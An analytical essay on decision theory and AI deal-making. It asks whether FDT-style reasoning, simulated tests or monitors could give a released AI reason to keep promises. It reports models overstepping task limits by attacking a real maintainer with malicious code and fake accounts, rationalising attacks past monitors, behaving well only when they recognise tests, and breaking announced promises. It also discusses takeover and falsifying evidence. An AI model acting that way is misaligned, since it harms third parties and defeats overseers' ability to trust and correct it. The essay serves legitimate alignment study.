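Judges can refuse an exploiter only if they recognise it. The 2TDT-1CDT puzzle concerns groups in which nobody can recognise the defectors. Its name refers to two agents who follow timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and one who follows CDT. The puzzle comes first in a list of open problems in cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), though another participant asked why anyone still considered it open.

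Dai answered thirteen years later with an evolutionary version. In a group of agents that follow TDT, UDT or FDT, a random mutation turns one into a causal decision theorist. Everyone knows this has happened, but not to whom. Two agents picked at random then play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The ordinary agents cooperate because each is probably facing another ordinary agent, and the mutant defects.

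Suppose a share d of a large group consists of such mutants. With the prison sentences above, a cooperator averages −2 − 2d and a mutant averages −1 − 2d, so a mutant always serves one year less on average. With 5 per cent mutants, for example, the averages are −2.1 and −1.1. If the cooperators all switched to defecting, they would get −3, so they do better by continuing to cooperate while d is below one half. Once mutants are the majority, the cooperators defect too, and the mutants lose their advantage.

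This is awkward for theories that people defend by pointing to their results. Dai notes that the mutant should avoid becoming a TDT agent or handing its decisions to a TDT AI. Dai asks how anyone can know that they are not in the mutant's position themselves, but does not conclude that TDT and related theories are wrong. According to Dai, Yudkowsky also came to think that the problem might be real.

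An untrustworthy AI that people cannot tell from trustworthy ones can benefit from the cooperation that the trustworthy ones make worthwhile. An AI that follows FDT could exploit that cooperation too, but only if its decision is separate from the trustworthy AIs' decisions. If they reason as it does, then when it imagines defecting it must imagine them defecting too, in which case people would not cooperate with any of them and it would gain nothing by defecting.

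The same problem weakens the judges in Soares's example. Suppose a judge recognises an exploiter with probability α and otherwise cooperates, so that the exploiter can cheat the judge as well. Exploiting then gives −1 − 2α(1 − r) on average, and cooperating with everyone is better only if

α(1 − r) > 1/2.

If 10 per cent of partners are rocks, judges must recognise exploiters more than about 56 per cent of the time to give the AI a reason to keep faith with everyone. If judges never recognise exploiters, the AI does best by defecting against everybody, like Dai's mutant. Aliens who meet the AI long after its release could look for evidence of what happened to the people who released it, but the AI would have had plenty of time to remove or falsify that evidence.

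### People who check afterwards

The judges could also be people. Soares considers keepers who promise to use their half of the universe to run many copies of the AI and reward those that honour the deal, so that the original cannot tell whether it is a copy. If the reward is 1 per cent of the universe, an AI that honours the deal ends up with 51 per cent, while one that refuses has the whole universe and prevents the keepers from running any copies. The reward therefore has to come from somewhere the AI does not control.

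Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that this reason could come from worlds where people succeed in building an AI that shares their values. These could be other branches of the quantum multiverse, where history went differently. People there would simulate many societies on the verge of building a powerful AI, convincingly enough to fool a young AI, and watch what it did after taking over. To pass, the AI must leave people on Earth alive and free. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm them, before it can work out whether its world is a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at best a server to run on.

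An AI that takes over in the real world would not know whether it was in one of the test simulations. Let q be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability q and loses one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − q. It therefore has a reason to spare them if q is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Soares replies in the comments that the number of simulations makes no difference. An AI that cares about real paperclips, wherever they are, will compare what the survivors give it in their worlds with what it gives up in its own. Matolcsi agrees that for such an AI, giving ten planets to each of a million copies is the same as giving ten million planets to one copy. So if people succeed in only one world in a million, they have to offer about a million planets for each planet they want spared.

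Sparing people may also mean giving up more than a planet, because it could delay the AI's expansion into space. Using an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi calculates that each year of delay would lose the AI one five-billionth of the reachable universe, or at most one hundred-millionth if aliens are expanding too. At the higher figure, if people survived in one world in a million, they would have to offer about 1 per cent of their universe for a year's delay. If they survived in half of all worlds, a hundred-millionth would be enough.

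Soares thinks the surviving worlds may be far rarer than people's uncertainty suggests. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of survival may be unsure whether the problem is easy, in which case nearly every world survives, or hard, in which case nearly none does. If turning failure into success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the survivors could hardly trade everything they had for one star. Matolcsi would also count worlds that diverged from ours as long as 200 years ago. Soares replies that more of those worlds may survive, but they have many more failed civilisations to rescue and less attachment to each. Others could also outbid the survivors. For example, an AI in another failed world might offer two planets of paperclips in return for one planet of staples.

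The plan also relies on the survivors to keep their word. One commenter points out that nothing people do today will bind their descendants, who will have no danger left to insure against. The survivors would then be in much the same position as the released AI, expected to keep a promise when nobody can make them. Matolcsi compares this to a child who solemnly promises to spend a hundred-millionth of any later fortune on action figures, and thinks the adult would usually do it. Yudkowsky and Soares used childhood promises to make nearly the opposite point, though they did not have promises this small in mind.

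Soares had argued that survivors could not know which failed civilisations really existed, but Matolcsi later persuaded him that they could look for a real species about to release an AI and use that as their test. He thinks the plan then amounts to aliens buying people, or recordings of their minds, from the AI that defeated them. He accepts that a share of aliens "not vanishingly small" might do so because they were party to an agreement, but he still expects the aliens' whims to matter a great deal and the result to be strange rather than nice.

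### Testing how the strong treat the weak

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) extends the idea to any powerful agent. Simulators convince an agent that it rules its universe, if necessary by editing its beliefs about mathematics and logic so that it thinks it has proved no rival could exist. They then watch how it treats weaker agents and reward kindness with resources from their own world. The essay claims only that an AI could never rule out being in such a test, and suggests this might be enough to make it spend 0.0000001 per cent of the universe on people.

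One commenter replies that some people's plans to run such tests to influence a superintelligence are weak evidence that anyone else runs them, since a powerful civilisation that had no trouble aligning its AIs would have no reason to. In the same discussion, Matolcsi asks how the AI could know what its simulators want. They might, for example, be crystal people who care only that nobody breaks rocks. The essay's answer is that the AI should be kind to every weaker agent, since there is room for all of them. Matolcsi replies that an AI that suspects someone has tampered with its logic cannot be sure what counts as an agent. Soares similarly objects that simulators in general might just as easily reward an AI for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews.

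Both tests reward an AI for treating people well, whether or not it agreed to. They therefore give it a reason to keep a promise only to the extent that the promise requires behavior the judges would reward anyway. Matolcsi accepts that survivors cannot get half a universe in a trade without giving up at least that much in return.

### Offers and threats

Some of these proposals would leave an AI that refuses worse off than if nobody had made them. Soares imagines people simulating an AI that cares only about its own sensory reward, and setting the reward to zero in every copy that betrays them. He counts this as a threat because the simulators spend resources on harming the AI to change what it does. An agent that gives in to threats will receive more of them, so he expects an AI that follows a logical decision theory to ignore this one. The threat would change the AI's behavior only if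 the simulators would carry it out even knowing for certain that it would achieve nothing, which is not true of people who make a threat because it might work.

A proposal is an offer if refusing it leaves the AI no worse off than if nobody had made it. Most of the proposals are offers by this test.

| Who judges | If the AI keeps faith | If it does not | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading partners who shun exploiters | It gets their trade | It gets no trade | Offer |
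| Matolcsi's survivors | It gets ten planets | It gets a server at best | Offer, for an AI that wants planets |
| Simulators who run karma tests | It gets extra resources | It gets less, without harsh punishment | Offer |
| Simulators who control its reward | It keeps its reward | Its copies get zero | Threat |

A trading partner who shuns the AI for exploiting others may give up a profitable deal, but the AI is still no worse off than if the two had never met.

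Whether a simulation is an offer or a threat can also depend on what the AI values. Soares argues that Matolcsi's plan becomes a threat to an AI that cares about how its copies fare on average, because the survivors would create many copies that do badly unless it cooperates. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to gain from being created, partly for moral reasons and partly to avoid making threats. If an AI cares mainly about survival, he would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with people, and give it at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them needlessly. An AI that cares about how many of its copies survive gains something even from the 25 per cent chance. But if it cares about the proportion that survive, the extra copies can leave it worse off than no simulations would, and it then has the same reason to ignore the simulations as any other threat.

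## What is known about how well people can predict AI systems

No laboratory has made a deal like this with an AI, so there is no data for calculating a_K and a_B. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people judge other people, how people predict language models, and how the models behave. Most of this evidence is about accuracy, and little of it is about whether a partner would have decided differently if the AI had been going to break its word.

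### People judging people

Parfit's driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and real people do much worse. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment, and were right 54 per cent of the time.

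The judges believed 61 per cent of the truths and 53 per cent of the lies. If their accuracy reflected real sensitivity, the threshold formula, with these rates as a_K and a_B, would give an agent a reason to keep promises that took up to 13.1 per cent of its gain. The limit would be 14.8 per cent if the judges had been equally good with lies and truths. Even the lower limit is far more than the hitchhiker owes. A traveller who met an ordinary driver would have a reason to pay up to about $131,000 for the lift, provided that the driver refused whenever she thought the promise was a lie.

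The separate rates for lies and truths come closer to measuring sensitivity than the overall 54 per cent does, because a judge who believed everybody would accept both equally often. When researchers choose at random who lies, any difference between the rates must come from the lying rather than from the kind of people who lie. But a promise can be sincere when made and broken later, in which case there is no lie for the partner to detect.

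In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people could predict whether others would cooperate. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a one-off prisoner's dilemma with each other for up to $3. Each participant predicted what the other two would do. The predictions were better than chance, even though anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative.

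Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and pooled them with the original study and two other replications. One of their three experiments found no ability to predict cooperation. In the pooled data, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who defected (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6).

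The implications for a bargain would depend on how trusting the players were. If they trusted half of the defectors, they trusted about 69 per cent of the cooperators, and the largest promise worth keeping would be 27 per cent of the gain. If they trusted 80 per cent of the defectors, they trusted about 90 per cent of the cooperators, and the limit would be 11 per cent. Players tended to predict cooperation too often, which suggests a limit towards the lower end of this range.

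In one of the experiments, players who already knew each other were right 70 per cent of the time, but chance would have given 74.5 per cent. A high accuracy rate therefore doesn't show that players can predict each other. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it compares predictions about cooperators with predictions about defectors. It still doesn't establish sensitivity, because cooperators and defectors are different people, and players may have gone by some general difference in manner, much as the predictor in an earlier example went by eye colour. The players also could not refuse the game, so the experiments measured what they predicted but not whether they would have agreed to play.

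A partner who deals with an AI through text has less information for predicting its behavior than someone who meets another person face to face. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem to be less accurate when people do not meet in person. An AI may also differ from its partner in ways that no two people differ from each other.

### People forecasting language models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without the model's explanations and then with them. The explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but they raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

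Without explanations, people's accuracy was 82 per cent on questions that adjusted something on a scale, but only 36 per cent on questions that reversed something the original question took for granted, which is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results may not carry over to newer models.

The jump in confidence could do harm in a bargain. Suppose a laboratory accepts deals with 50 per cent of the AIs that would keep their promises and 40 per cent of those that would break them. A convincing explanation then adds 30 percentage points to both rates, so the laboratory accepts more deals but is no better at telling which AIs to trust. The largest share of its gain that an AI has a reason to give up to keep a promise falls from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

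This experiment measured accuracy. GPT-4 had no reason to mislead anyone, and the questions did not concern its plans. To measure sensitivity, researchers could train two versions of a model that are alike in conversation but differ in whether they would keep a final deal, and then count how often people accept a deal from each. Even this test would be limited, because an AI that wants to be released may hide its plans better than the models trained for the test.

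### Asking the AI

A laboratory that cannot predict what an AI will do might question it instead, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that the answers may reveal little. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

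Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

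After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The other model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the same answer and never attacked. Across these models, the answer varied almost not at all with what the model would do, so a partner who relied on it would have trusted Mythos 5, one of the six, as readily as Opus 5.5. The wording of the question mattered, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

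Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, an AI could answer the laboratory's questions sincerely and still be wrong about what it would do once released. This may be a bigger problem for Kaarel's proposal than lying would be. The experiment does not show that the models lie about their plans, because nobody asked them to promise anything or to predict their own behaviour.

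Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can get past monitors, because the written reasoning makes the action look acceptable.

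A released AI would face a similar temptation. Under FDT, it owes its partner nothing if the partner was only guessing, and the AI itself judges whether that was so. An AI that reasoned as Mythos 5 did would conclude more often than the evidence warranted that its partner had been careless.

### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

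| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. An AI that recognises tests can behave well in them whatever it plans to do elsewhere, so people can't rely on its record to predict its final decision. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

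Suppose a model attacks in 60 per cent of the challenges it takes to be genuine and in none of those it recognises as alignment tests. Its overall rate would fall to 1 per cent only if it recognised more than 98 per cent of the challenges as tests. Test recognition could therefore explain all of Opus 5's improvement only if Opus 5 recognised almost every test. It may have done so, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time.

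A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that its situation is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

An AI may also have a clean record because it lacked the opportunity to attack. When Opus 5 and the later Claude models held back, their main stated reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so its perfect score is weak evidence of what it would do if attacking were easy. Releasing an AI from a box would remove most such obstacles. In a separate discussion of its sabotage tests, UK AISI acknowledges that it might miss sophisticated models that act only when confident of success.

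The rates in the table measure how AIs behave in simulations. With enough realistic scenarios, they could make forecasts of ordinary behaviour more accurate. They would make forecasts sensitive to whether an AI planned to cheat after release only if such an AI also behaved differently from an honest one in the tests, and the AIs best able to recognise a test are the least likely to behave differently in it.

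### Reading the mechanism

An AI has less control over a partner who can look inside its network than over one who relies on its words and actions. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally, and they are trying to make such inspection possible.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described his team's shift to a more pragmatic approach. The team now grounds its work in tasks on present-day models where researchers can check whether a method succeeds. Anthropic's research into evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one influence on the change. If a tool could detect when an AI thought it was being tested, people would know which of its good behavior in the laboratory to discount.

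None of this lets a person derive an AI's choice from its code, as FairBot does, but a bargain may work with weaker prediction. Suppose a laboratory's monitor read an AI's internal activity and passed 95 per cent of AIs that would keep a deal and 70 per cent of those that would break it. The monitor would be a poor defence against a dangerous AI, since most deal-breakers would pass. But if the laboratory released only the AIs that passed, an AI would have a reason to keep a promise to hand over up to 26 per cent of what it gained from being released, as long as it believed that those rates applied to it.

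It is hard to measure how often a monitor correctly predicts whether an AI will keep a promise. Researchers would have to test the monitor on AIs whose later conduct they already knew, then hope that it worked equally well on an AI whose conduct they did not know. A monitor may also interpret most of a network's activity correctly but miss the small part that concerns the promise.

A monitor that reads the AI's thoughts before its release may also find no plan to cheat, because the AI may not have formed one yet. In Soares's story, the AI asks whether its keeper was guessing only after it has taken over. To help the laboratory predict whether the AI will keep the deal, the monitor would have to reveal how the AI will decide when that question comes up.

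### Whether models keep their promises

Experiments on promise keeping show how current models behave when they would gain by breaking a promise. The results provide an estimate of how many of the models a laboratory might encounter would keep their promises, which is useful for deciding whether to trust a model. They do not measure how well anyone can tell which models will keep their promises.

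*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six standard one-off games. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then privately chose what to do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. In games with only two options, they took more than 70 per cent of the opportunities to gain by doing so. They usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

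However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models did not follow statements they had not chosen. A model might reasonably treat such a statement as less binding than its own promise, and the players had agreed to nothing in return.

In a later experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let models make their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements in one game and 15.3 per cent in another. Across the games, Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from none to 61.9 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. A model's record in one game was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, even though all the games were small and artificial.

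Opus 4.6 also changed its behaviour between rounds of the same game. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second, after seeing the results of the first. A laboratory that releases an AI only once would have no second round in which the AI's behaviour could change this way.

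The private plans are rare evidence of something like sensitivity, because each plan can be compared with what the same model did in the same round. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the plans described more than 90 per cent of the breaches in advance. If a partner had read the plans, rejected every model that planned to break its word, and never mistakenly rejected one that would keep it, a_B would have been below 0.1, which is low enough to support promises of up to 90 per cent of the gain. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or all of them lose, GPT-5.2's plans described only 4.5 per cent of its breaches, so the limit would have been 4.5 per cent of the gain.

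But the other players could not read the models' plans, so the models had no reason to hide them. If release had depended on the plan, a model that intended to cheat would have had a reason to write a false one. Shi and colleagues also caution that the written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Some broken announcements hurt no one. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama models kept announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off. Counting broken announcements would group these models with ones that cheat.

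The trust game has the same order of moves as the laboratory's bargain. A sender gives points to a receiver, who then decides how many to return. In a single game, a purely selfish receiver returns nothing, and a purely selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing. People usually trust each other more than that. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that models could imitate how people begin to trust in a single game, but repaid trust very differently from people when the game was repeated. Someone who expected a model to behave like a person would therefore predict its behavior wrongly more often in longer dealings.

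*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses the same game to estimate how disposed a model is to repay trust, and tests whether this changes with the character of the person who trusts it. The test matters because a model with a good average record could still cheat the partners who understand it least, like the car dealer imagined by Yudkowsky and Soares, who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else.

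Models also make promises they cannot keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents whose abilities depend on how someone has set them up, such as whether they can store information between sessions. An agent without such a memory may still promise to remember something. Because it cannot keep that promise, there is no later decision to predict. An AI that promises to bind its far more capable successor may be making the same mistake on a larger scale.

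### Reasoning about Newcomb-like problems

DTBench, the main test of decision-theoretic reasoning in language models, grew out of a dataset that the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory would recommend, and 130 about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent on those questions.

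The best models understand these problems well. A model that understands functional decision theory can work out that it should pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, who can predict it, and that it has no reason to pay a partner who was guessing. Its score on these problems measures how accurately it reasons, not how well a person can predict it.

The attitude questions come closer to measuring what the laboratory wants to know, but most of them do not distinguish FDT from evidential decision theory. A model could therefore give the answers FDT recommends throughout the test and still break its deal once released, just as an evidential decision theorist in Parfit's hitchhiker refuses to pay after reaching the city.

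When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials. Such preferences can shift with training. In another experiment in 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, using a method that rewarded each attempt for doing better than the others in its group. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct one, although nobody had told it to change its views.

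Researchers also use these questions to measure agreement between models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) scores two models' similarity by how often they choose the same answers, and finds that telling models about their similarity can lead them to cooperate. An FDT agent would cooperate with a close enough copy, but so would a model that had merely learned that it should be kind to models like itself. The raw score also needs careful interpretation, because two models answering at random would agree about 34 per cent of the time.

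No current model is known to run on FDT, and a model can answer like an FDT agent without being one. It can give the theory's answer to Newcomb's problem because it has read many discussions of the problem, while something else determines how it acts when doing its work. *When Agents Lie* provides a small example. Five copies of GPT-5.2 playing the Diner's Dilemma all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each. If all five had ordered the cheap dish, they would have earned 3 each. An FDT agent that knew the other diners were copies reasoning as it did would have ordered the cheap dish. The Llama models did order it, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they did so for that reason.
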